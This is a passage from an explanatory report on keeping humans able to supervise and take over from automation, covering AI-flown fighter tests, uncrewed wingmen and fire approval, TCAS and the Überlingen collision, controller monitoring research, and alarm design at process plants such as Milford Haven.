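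Officials told Defense News (2024) that the AI had performed well, but wouldn't say how often it beat the human pilot. The flights showed that a learned program can fly close combat under test conditions, but didn't establish whether it does so better than a person. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during testing, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. According to Aerospace America, engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or airborne. This let the team improve the software quickly, but left little flight experience with any one version.

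In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in the X-62A while AI agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter with a pilot aboard. The software manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire.

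More recent work on the X-62A has turned to avoiding missiles. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project, Have Remy, to Auto GCAS, with missiles in place of terrain. A project representative quoted in Defense One (2026) saw uses for the technology in both uncrewed aircraft and tools for pilots.

Auto GCAS is only a partial model for automatic missile evasion. A missile, like the ground, may leave a pilot too little time to react. But terrain is fixed and mapped, while the computer has to infer a missile's path from sensor data that an enemy can manipulate. If a false signal could trigger an evasive turn, an enemy could drive aircraft away from a target without firing. A low rate of false activations in peacetime tests wouldn't rule this out.

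### What a safety pilot can and cannot catch

A safety pilot can stop the software if the aircraft drifts towards the edge of the test area, descends towards an altitude limit or begins to oscillate. These problems usually develop over several seconds, so a test pilot watching for them should have time to respond.

A safety pilot cannot react in time to a sudden wrong turn at close range. Two aircraft flying head-on at 250 metres per second each close 610 metres in 1.2 seconds. If the safety pilot takes 0.7 seconds to react and the aircraft immediately makes a 5 g turn, it moves only about 6 metres sideways before they meet, which is less than an F-16's wingspan. Protection has to come earlier, from separation rules that the software must obey and from a pilot who intervenes before the aircraft are that close.

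A safety pilot also can't see a software fault while the aircraft is flying well. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software and none had needed a takeover, the true rate of necessary takeovers could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The estimate would be even less reliable for later versions of the software, or for weather and opponents that the tests did not include.

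These pilots also had one main job, whereas the Air Force ultimately wants a pilot to manage the wider battle while software does the close-in flying. Defence Connect reports that the Test Pilot School has been measuring how far pilots trust the software to do this. A pilot who trusts it enough to look away has more time for other decisions but is much less able to act as its safety pilot.

### Directing uncrewed wingmen

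Uncrewed wingmen, which the US Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), are jet-powered drones that will fly with crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and weapons, and take on some of the risk.

A pilot already flying a fighter can't also steer a second aircraft by hand, so the pilot has to give it a task, such as searching an area or following a target, along with limits on where it may go and what it may do. That aircraft's software then chooses the route and flies it. The work is divided the same way as with Sheridan's undersea arm, except that the pilot also has an aircraft to fly and an enemy to watch.

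The Air Force allows only a human operator to decide to fire a weapon, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), an official release. In a test on 15 July 2026, the YFQ-44A, a prototype built by the defence company Anduril, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that the software found the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course, a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile. The missile was inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in Stassis's *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

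The person was therefore in the loop for the shot and on the loop for nearly everything else. The quality of the approval thus depends on the earlier stages. If the software has selected the wrong aircraft and the supervisor sees only what the software presents, approval adds little, as with the Patriot crews of 2003. The test used a ground supervisor and a digital target, so it showed that the sequence works but not that a busy fighter pilot would catch a mistaken identification.

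Approval also determines part of what happens if the radio link fails. A wingman that can't receive an order to fire has to hold its weapons. It still needs instructions for flying, and the safest choice depends on where it is:

| Response to a lost link | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home by a planned route | Predictable to other pilots | Leaves the crewed fighter without support |
| Circle and wait for the link | May recover quickly | An easy target, with limited fuel |
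| Continue the last task without firing | Keeps the formation together | The task may no longer make sense |

Large military drones commonly fly a preplanned route when they lose their link. In combat, the enemy may be what cuts a wingman's link. If jamming reliably stops the aircraft from firing, it becomes the obvious defence, and commanders will want to be able to authorise a shot in advance. According to the official release, the wingman can run the weapons sequence "within pilot-defined parameters". Parameters covering only one identified target for the next 20 seconds would preserve most of the pilot's decision. Permission to attack anything hostile in an area for an hour would leave the important judgement to the machine, even though a person had technically approved the attack.

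### How many wingmen, and how much work

In 2023 Kendall based the Air Force's plans on two wingmen for each of 500 crewed fighters. This gives the long-term goal of about 1,000 wingmen reported in Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The two-to-one ratio was a planning assumption, not a measured limit on how many wingmen a pilot can supervise (fan-out).

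Trials so far have shown more about operating the aircraft than about pilots' workload. In July 2026 an experimental unit flew several YFQ-44A sorties from Creech Air Force Base, some alongside crewed aircraft. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the unit assessed servicing, refuelling, weapons loading and relaunch, using inert missiles. The results are useful for running a fleet from small bases but can't show how many wingmen a pilot can direct.

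The drone supervisors in Cummings and Mitchell's study made more serious mistakes when they were busy, even though they weren't also flying a fighter. A manageable average workload in a trial may be misleading, because wingmen in the same formation are likely to meet the same threat together. Their requests will then reach the pilot together, when the pilot's own aircraft is also in danger.

The choice of software could add to the pilot's work. The Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft, and six companies can compete to supply it. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are going first, and the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. Competition may produce better software, but two programs can carry out the same order differently. A pilot who has learned to predict one wingman may misread another that looks identical, unless the Air Force also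 standardises what each command means and how the aircraft reports its actions.

The programme is moving quickly. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June 2026, four months early, and expects more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade. A crash earlier in 2026 temporarily halted flights of a prototype called Dark Merlin, apparently the General Atomics aircraft, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026).

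In September, the Air Force named the two aircraft Vengeance and Fury and set a target of at least 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032, as Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) reports. In November, a YFQ-42 fired a missile from its internal weapons bay. Its manufacturer, GA-ASI, was still building aircraft with its own money while the government developed its funding plans (GA-ASI, 2026).

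### Speed against judgement

Supporters of faster machines can point to pilots who are alive because Auto GCAS acted without waiting for them. They can also argue that a side whose aircraft pause for human decisions will lose to a faster enemy, a concern that partly shaped the Air Force's 2009 plan. They can add that when software handles the flying, the pilot has more time to judge whether an attack makes sense.

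Critics can accept the case for Auto GCAS and reject the comparison with weapons. Everyone agrees that a working aircraft shouldn't hit the ground, and the machine can measure how close it is to doing so. But the machine's sensors may not detect the facts that determine whether another aircraft is hostile, has lost its radio or is trying to surrender. If the missing fact is in a message at headquarters, a faster computer only reaches the wrong answer sooner. Leaving the flying to software may also give pilots more time but make them less aware of what is happening, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

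The delay from requiring a person's approval matters more at short range. Two aircraft closing at 500 metres per second from 50 kilometres apart will meet in 100 seconds. If a pilot takes 10 seconds to consider a shot, the gap shrinks by 5 kilometres, or a tenth. That could matter if the enemy can fire first, but 10 seconds may also be long enough to check with another aircraft or a commander. At 3 kilometres, the aircraft would meet before the 10 seconds were up. Requiring approval is therefore much less of a disadvantage for long-range missiles than in a dogfight, where the pilot would have to decide to engage before the aircraft got that close.

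## Keeping a monitor able to take over in air traffic control

Airliners usually have far more time to avoid each other than fighters in a dogfight. Air traffic control uses that time to check for conflicts in successive layers, each covering a shorter period ahead and catching what the earlier ones missed. People still do most of the work of keeping aircraft apart. If software takes over more of it, controllers will have to watch traffic they aren't directing and step in when the software fails, which experiments suggest people do poorly.

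### How the layers work

The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) divides collision prevention into planning, separation and collision avoidance. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation agency, describes two systems for collision avoidance. The short-term conflict alert warns the controller, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns the pilots.

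| Layer | Typical look-ahead | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Months to about 20 minutes | Airspace designers and traffic managers | Separate routes and limit the traffic entering each sector |
| Tactical control | Up to about 20 minutes | Sector controller | Change an aircraft's heading, altitude or speed |
| Short-term conflict alert | Up to about 2 minutes | Sector controller | Give an urgent instruction |
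| TCAS traffic advisory | 20–48 seconds | Pilots | Look for the other aircraft and prepare, without manoeuvring |
| TCAS resolution advisory | 15–35 seconds | Pilots, or the autopilot on some Airbus aircraft | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed |

TCAS sends a signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, usually once a second, and calculates each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes. It then estimates when each one will be closest. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

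Because these warnings depend on time instead of distance, they can come before aircraft have lost the required separation. Two airliners flying head-on at 250 metres per second each are 17.5 kilometres apart 35 seconds before they meet. Controllers of high-altitude traffic commonly keep aircraft either 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In more than two-thirds of European resolution advisories, the aircraft still had the required separation when the advisory was issued. Many advisories involve an aircraft about to level off safely below or above another, because TCAS uses the aircraft's vertical speed and has no information about the altitude where the pilot intends to level off.

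Pilots have 5 seconds to start responding to a first order, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. If TCAS strengthens or reverses the order, they have 2½ seconds and must accelerate at a third of gravity. For an aircraft in level flight that receives an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the height gained by the closest point is roughly:

| Warning time | Pilot starts after 5 seconds | Pilot starts after 10 seconds |
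|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 710 feet | 585 feet |
| 25 seconds | 460 feet | 335 feet |
| 15 seconds | 210 feet | 85 feet |

A five-second delay always loses 125 feet, which is tolerable with 35 seconds of warning but is more than half the gain with 15. The driving studies showed that these are short times for a person, but TCAS has already diagnosed the problem and chosen the response. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre, which puts the pilots on the loop for it. EUROCONTROL reports that about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were flying with this function enabled by September 2021.

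### How a TCAS order takes the controller out of the loop

During a short-term conflict alert, the controller is in the loop. The alert offers no solution, so nothing happens until the controller chooses an instruction and the pilot carries it out. A TCAS order takes the controller out of the loop for that conflict within seconds. The pilot must follow the order even if the controller has said the opposite, and once the pilot reports it, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller can still watch the screen and pass on information about other traffic.

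According to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, the controller stops being responsible for an aircraft's separation when the aircraft leaves its assigned path to obey TCAS, or when the pilot reports the TCAS order. The aircraft may therefore start to manoeuvre before the controller knows that responsibility has changed. Drozdowski, in *ACAS Bulletin 19*, adds that pilots' reports are sometimes too fragmented for the controller to understand the situation. Some countries display TCAS orders on the controller's screen automatically, but the information can arrive several seconds late, when the order may already have changed.

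The ground alert should come at least 30 seconds before the first TCAS order. If the controller takes 10 seconds to notice the alert and choose an instruction and 5 seconds to say it, and the pilot takes another 5 to respond, the aircraft has only 10 seconds to move before TCAS may issue its own order. The alert can come much later than intended, sometimes after the TCAS order, because ground radar updates only every 4 to 10 seconds and the two systems calculate risk differently.

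### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. German investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late, and that the Tupolev's crew had followed his instruction to descend even after their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb.

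A centre in Zurich was controlling the two aircraft, which were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Because of maintenance, the controller's screen wasn't showing visual conflict alerts and the main telephone line was down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment but couldn't reach him by phone.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
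|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS order |
| 8 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended together. The controller could not know about the TCAS orders in the cockpits, and he apparently missed the Boeing crew's report. He had returned to his other workstation, thinking he had solved the problem.

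Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS orders alone would probably have prevented the collision. Two protective layers can therefore be less safe than one if both can act on the same aircraft at once and nobody has decided which has priority.

### What changed afterwards

Before the Überlingen collision, guidance on whether pilots should follow TCAS or a controller was scattered and inconsistent. Under ICAO's 1997 training objectives, pilots were to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. But ICAO's Rules of the Air stressed the pilot's responsibility for choosing the action to best avert a collision, and the Tupolev's operating manual gave more weight to controllers' instructions. In *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter sent two months after the collision, ICAO asked governments to make the priority of TCAS clear in national documents and train crews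 to follow it. A report on a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 prompted the letter, which mentioned Überlingen only as an accident still under investigation.

Current procedures are firmer and say that pilots must never manoeuvre against a TCAS order. A pilot who receives a contradictory instruction replies "unable, TCAS RA" (resolution advisory). Pilots still sometimes follow the controller or their own judgement instead. EUROCONTROL warns that this can be more dangerous than having no TCAS, because the two aircraft's systems have already coordinated their orders, which are designed for both crews to comply.

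The software also had a weakness. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), version 7.0 did not reverse an order if two aircraft changing altitude together stayed within 100 feet of each other, and this was a contributory factor at Überlingen and in the Japanese accident. Version 7.1 fixed the problem. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it also replaced the ambiguous announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". All aircraft covered by the European mandate needed the new version by 1 December 2015, according to EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014), more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision.

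Controllers can also avoid contradicting TCAS by telling aircraft to turn instead of climb or descend. EUROCONTROL advises this when two aircraft are dangerously close and nobody has reported a TCAS order. TCAS orders are only vertical, so a turn can't oppose one, although a pilot already responding to TCAS may be unable to do both.

### Why watching is harder than controlling

The controller at Überlingen had too much to do, whereas a controller who only monitors automation may have too little.

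Vigilance declines even in people who are trying hard. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used this research to argue that when designers ask people to watch for rare failures, they ask for something people can't do. She also pointed out that automation takes away the practice that keeps operators skilled, even though they need more skill than usual when it fails.

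Complacency has more to do with where people direct their attention. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people performed several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. Those whose system was consistently reliable missed more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. People detected the failures well when monitoring the engines was their only task. Much of the problem, then, was that the other tasks seemed to need their attention more.

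On an ordinary day, it can be reasonable for a controller to answer a pilot's request before checking an automated decision, because the request needs an immediate answer and almost every check finds no error. If a controller reviews 60 automated decisions an hour and one in 10,000 is wrong, an error appears on average every 167 hours, or about once in 28 shifts with six hours at the screen.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested people on a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness was smaller with intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to people receiving answers instead of working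 them out. A controller who sends an aircraft to a new altitude expects it to go there and checks that it does, while a controller watching software do this has to reconstruct the plan.

### Evidence from air traffic controllers

Experience doesn't fully protect controllers from the effects of passive monitoring. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, compared controllers directing simulated traffic with controllers monitoring aircraft whose pilots were responsible for separation. Controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they were only monitoring, particularly in heavy traffic. In a real control room, they would monitor for much longer than they did in the simulation.

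In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), the same two researchers tested experienced controllers with software that warned of conflicts. When the software was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the software. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often.

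Endsley and Rodgers (1998) had 20 controllers watch replays of real traffic in which aircraft had come too close, then paused the replays and asked what they remembered. The controllers had large gaps in their awareness, especially with more aircraft on the screen. The study had no comparison group actively controlling the traffic, so some of those gaps may be normal in busy work.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found that more automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, which in air traffic control is the difference between highlighting a conflict and recommending a turn. The analysis combined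 results by statistical significance, so it doesn't reliably estimate the size of the effect in a control room. Research in nuclear control rooms has also challenged the pattern.

An automated system can be safer overall even if controllers monitor it poorly. Suppose controllers working alone miss 100 out of 100,000 conflicts, while software misses ten. If inattentive controllers catch only three of those ten, seven remain, far fewer than 100. The comparison is less favourable if the software's failures happen at the same time. An outage on a busy afternoon could leave one controller with every conflict in the sector when that controller is least prepared.

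### What helps people stay ready

Having people do an automated task by hand for a while can improve their monitoring when the automation resumes. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. After about 40 minutes with automation, participants were detecting few of its failures. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and they detected significantly more of its later failures than participants who had no manual period. Detection improved whether everyone took the task back or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

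The result supports scheduling manual work for controllers, but it doesn't establish how much they need. The participants weren't controllers, and the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, which is too short to show whether ten minutes would preserve a skill over several years. Working manually in live traffic also means losing the automation's benefits for a while, so a centre may prefer to schedule this work in quiet periods or on a simulator.

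In adaptive allocation, software takes over a task when the controller is busy and returns it when they have time. Kaber, Wright and colleagues (2005) tested this with 40 participants in a simplified air traffic control task. Adaptive allocation worked better when software helped gather information or carry out actions than when it helped with analysis and decisions. People may find it easier to resume a physical task than to pick up reasoning they didn't start. A handback also shouldn't surprise the controller, who would otherwise have to work out which tasks have been handed back as well as what the traffic is doing.

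Displays that show what the automation will do next should make its plan easier to follow. Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher and airline-qualified pilot, argues in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that systems should announce their state, any coming change and any reason an expected change may not happen. He draws on Dekker and Woods's warning about automation that is powerful, wrong and silent. He makes a good design argument but doesn't test it. Cockpits already display the autopilot's mode, and an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that airline pilots often failed to notice when it changed. A display of intent therefore has to attract attention when the plan changes and be unobtrusive enough at other times that controllers don't ignore it.

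Controllers should experience the automation's mistakes in training, not just be told that they are possible. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the software make occasional wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice, but some participants still followed false advice. Barshi recommends that controllers maintain "proper paranoia", the expectation that a reliable system may do something strange at any moment. This expectation is hard to sustain when nothing strange happens for months, so the training probably needs repeating.

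Of these remedies, a period of manual control has the most direct evidence for helping people notice later failures. No experiment here shows that any of them makes a monitor perform as well as someone actively controlling traffic, so designers still need to give the monitor more time.

### Automation on trial

The newest American system, SMART, works in the planning layer, where people have the most time. The US transportation secretary unveiled the $875-million software tool in September 2026. It recommends routes and schedules to traffic managers, who decide whether to accept them. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that SMART uses more than 200 sources of data, including weather and congestion, and that the rollout will begin at three airports around Washington. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, as the president of their union says in AVweb's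 *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

If SMART made a bad recommendation, the controller and TCAS could still prevent a collision, but the recommendation could overload the controller by sending too many aircraft to one sector. Critics have focused on where the FAA is testing SMART. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes one of the airports, said the agency shouldn't use his constituents as "guinea pigs". *FAA soll KI-Pilotprojekt für Fluglotsen in Washington aussetzen* reports that other members of Congress have also called for a halt.

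In Britain, Project Bluebird is developing AI agents that do the controller's tactical work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes assessing them with a version of the basic course for trainee controllers, because good controlling is hard to capture in a few measurements. Aerospace America reports that the project also planned a trial for 2026 in which an agent would receive live data but send its instructions only to simulated copies of the aircraft. Researchers could then compare its decisions with the controllers' without risk to passengers. The trial would not test how well controllers supervise the agent, because they would still be directing the traffic themselves.

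The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested a digital controller called DIRC that performs selected tasks and coordinates the division of work with a human controller. In simulations, these teams handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. If a centre used all the extra capacity and the software then failed, the human controller would be left with 25% more traffic than the limit for a person. To prevent this, the centre would need to keep some capacity unused or have other controllers ready to help.

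EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, which controls high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, has tried to avoid the monitoring role altogether. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, describes two ways to reach full automation. The centre could automate more and more functions for all traffic, but it would inevitably pass through a stage in which operators monitor software that makes most of the decisions. It chose instead to fully automate the control of simple traffic and gradually expand what counts as simple. Controllers would keep handling complex traffic, with software support.

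The centre's prototype, ARGOS, calculates conflict-free solutions. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says the future system will propose the best ones to controllers and carry out some by itself in certain conditions, such as at night. The ground system can send an aircraft a new altitude by data link and then check that the pilots have selected it, much as a controller listens to a pilot repeat an instruction.

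This plan reduces the out-of-the-loop problem but doesn't eliminate it. A simple flight can become complex if an engine fails or a thunderstorm blocks its route, and the controller who receives it may not have been following it. Somebody must also decide which flights count as simple, and controllers who handle only difficult traffic may no longer get the easy cases they learned on. Hendrickx expects the automation to free more time for simulator training, which could help controllers stay in practice and prepare for unusual failures.

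ARGOS's separation targets could make the handover easier. Its solutions must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. The margin presumably grows because predictions become less certain. If the software stopped and every aircraft continued as predicted, the controller would have about eight minutes to understand the traffic before the first conflict. An unexpected turn or a pilot's mistake could cause a conflict much sooner.

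Sabatini, Pongsakornsathien and Gardi argue in *Trusted Autonomy in ATM and Avionics Systems* that approving every manoeuvre would overwhelm people once cities have dense drone traffic, so controllers should supervise and be able to veto an action or do the task manually. They also warn that moving abruptly to this role without suitable training could make controllers complacent and less skilled.

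European guidance classifies these arrangements by how much authority the person keeps. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the EU's air traffic research partnership, refers to six levels set out by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). At the lowest two, the AI assists a person. The middle two cover human-AI teaming. In cooperation, the AI performs assigned tasks towards the person's goal, while in collaboration the two share a goal and adjust their plans together. At the highest two levels, the AI makes decisions, which a person can override at the fifth level but not at the sixth. The roadmap would let automation handle flights only within a scope defined in advance.

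| System | What the software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | Recommends routes and schedules | Whether to accept them, and how to separate aircraft |
| Project Bluebird's planned trial | Instructs simulated aircraft | Every instruction to a real aircraft |
| DIRC in simulation | Performs selected tasks | How to handle the tasks that remain theirs |
| ARGOS as planned | Separates simple traffic and proposes solutions for the rest | How to separate complex traffic, and which traffic is simple enough to hand over |

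## Designing alarms and intervention points in process control

The operator of a refinery or chemical plant usually has more time to respond than an air traffic controller, because large volumes of liquid heat up, cool down and change level slowly. One person can therefore watch hundreds of control loops. The designer has to decide which problems should interrupt that person, and which the plant must handle automatically because a person would respond too late.

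### The layers of a plant

A plant has several layers of control and protection, and the operator's place differs from one to the next.

| Layer | Usual time scale | What happens | Operator's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control | Seconds | Controllers hold each flow, level, temperature and pressure at its target | On the loop |
| Optimising control | Minutes to hours | Software moves those targets to save energy or raise output | On the loop |
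| Alarm and response | Minutes | The operator diagnoses the problem and corrects it | In the loop |
| Automatic shutdown | Seconds or less | Separate equipment closes valves and stops the process | Out of the loop once it starts |
| Relief and containment | Immediate | Relief valves open, and walls around tanks hold spills | Out of the loop |

The optimising layer often uses model predictive control. The software uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of different sequences of adjustments over the next few minutes or hours. It makes the first adjustment in the best sequence, measures the result and calculates again. Operators set the limits it must stay within and can switch it off.

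Alarms are the only protection layer that depends on a person to act. Engineers accept that weakness because an automatic shutdown is expensive. It can stop production for days, and restarting a plant carries its own risks. An operator who starts a spare pump in time avoids the shutdown. If the operator doesn't, the shutdown system acts automatically, using its own sensors and valves so that a fault in the ordinary controls is less likely to disable it too.

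### How much time a slow process gives

For example, a unit might shut down when the drum that collects liquid below it holds 27 cubic metres. Liquid normally builds up at no more than 0.5 cubic metres a minute. If the designer allows the operator ten minutes to respond, and a spare pump needs two more to take effect, the alarm must sound at 21 cubic metres, 6 below the shutdown point.

An upset elsewhere in the plant could send liquid into the drum at 3 cubic metres a minute. The level would then rise from the alarm point to the shutdown point in two minutes. The pump needs all of that time, which leaves no time for an operator to respond. Lowering the alarm point can't solve this, because 12 minutes of warning would require 36 cubic metres, more than the drum holds, so the pump has to start automatically.

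Chemical reactions can mislead an operator more badly, because heat speeds them up. As a rule of thumb, the rate doubles with every 10°C. If a reactor has lost its cooling and its temperature is rising by r degrees a minute, the time left before it rises another D degrees is about

(14.4 / r) × (1 − 2^(−D/10)) minutes

At 80°C, with the temperature rising by half a degree a minute, the formula predicts that it will reach a limit of 120°C in 27 minutes. An operator who extends the trend in a straight line would expect it to take 80. The first 20 degrees take nearly 22 minutes and the last 20 take just over five, so an operator who waits to see whether the trend continues may lose most of the time available. Displaying the predicted time to the limit would help more than displaying the temperature.

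### Deciding whether an alarm should exist

In modern control systems, engineers can add an alarm to almost any measurement at no cost, so plants accumulate thousands. Alarm rationalisation is a review that makes each one justify its place. For every alarm, the engineers write down:

1. the hazard or loss that it warns of;
2. what the operator should do;
3. how long the operator has to do it, after subtracting the time the plant takes to respond;
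4. what will happen if nobody does anything.

If the second answer is "nothing", they delete the alarm, though the information may still belong on a display or in a log. The third answer shows whether a person can do the job at all, and they use the third and fourth answers together to set the alarm's priority.

| Proposed alarm | Operator's action | Time available | If nobody acts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
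| Drum level high | Start the spare pump | 10 minutes | The unit shuts down | Keep |
| Spare pump running | None | – | Nothing | Delete, and show it on the display |
| Reactor hot, cooling lost | Cut the feed and start emergency cooling | 15 minutes | The relief valve opens | Keep, with high priority |
| Compressor about to surge | Open a recycle valve | 2 seconds | The compressor is damaged | Automate |
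| Second sensor on the hot reactor | The same as for the first | 15 minutes | The same | Combine with the first |

Even a justified alarm can be a nuisance at the wrong time. A low-flow alarm, for example, is useful when a pump should be running, but not after someone has stopped it for maintenance. Engineers can program the system to suppress alarms triggered by a known equipment state, but they have to check the suppression rules as carefully as the alarms themselves, because a wrong rule can hide a real problem.

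### How many alarms an operator can handle

Two documents dominate alarm design: the American standard ISA-18.2, and Publication 191 from EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment. The current, fourth edition of Publication 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has sections on the operator's role and on designing around the user. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, both documents and the international standard IEC 62682 give 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

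Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the finer scale in EEMUA's 1999 guidelines:

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 | The goal |
| Normal operation | 2 | Manageable |
| Normal operation | 5 | Probably too demanding |
| First ten minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 | Manageable |
| First ten minutes of an upset | More than 20 | Hard to cope with |

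The numbers come largely from the experience of the companies that helped write the guidance, but arithmetic supports them. If an alarm takes three minutes to understand and deal with, two alarms every ten minutes would take up 36 minutes of the operator's time each hour, and five every ten minutes would take up 90.

Plants often miss the target of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes. A study of 37 operator consoles, reported in Chemical Processing, found an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes in normal operation. About a third of the consoles met the target, which shows that it is achievable.

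An average alarm rate doesn't show whether alarms arrive in bursts. A console with 150 alarms a day averages about one every ten minutes, which looks excellent, even if 100 of them arrive in the same quarter of an hour. The guidance therefore also defines an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of a flood that starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Because the end threshold is lower, a system hovering around ten doesn't switch in and out of a flood every few minutes.

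### 275 alarms at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Hours later, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe near a flare drum, a vessel that catches liquid before the gas is burned off. The resulting cloud exploded and injured 26 people.

The underlying fault was a control valve that was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, so liquid flowed into a vessel and couldn't leave. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds that the displays gave no overview of the process, that engineers had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

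Investigators found that the two operators received 275 alarms in roughly the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is about one every 2.3 seconds, or roughly 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. Even if the operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

If reading an alarm, relating it to the others and deciding what to do took only 30 seconds, the 275 alarms would have needed more than two and a quarter hours of work. Two people had about 22 minutes between them, enough for 44 alarms. Handling all 275 in time would have taken a dozen or more operators, who would also have had to coordinate with each other.

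During an alarm flood, operators silence alarms without reading them and have to guess which ones matter. Good priorities can help them spot the few important alarms, but most of the alarms at Milford Haven were assigned high priority. An overview display could have helped by showing that more liquid was entering part of the plant than was leaving it, which no single alarm showed.

IChemE concludes that each alarm should have a documented response and that the number of alarms should not exceed what the operator can monitor. It also recommends that a critically high liquid level in a flare drum should promptly trigger automatic removal of the liquid. The last chance to prevent a spill then does not depend on the people who are likely to be busiest at that moment.

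### How much a safety case can rely on the operator

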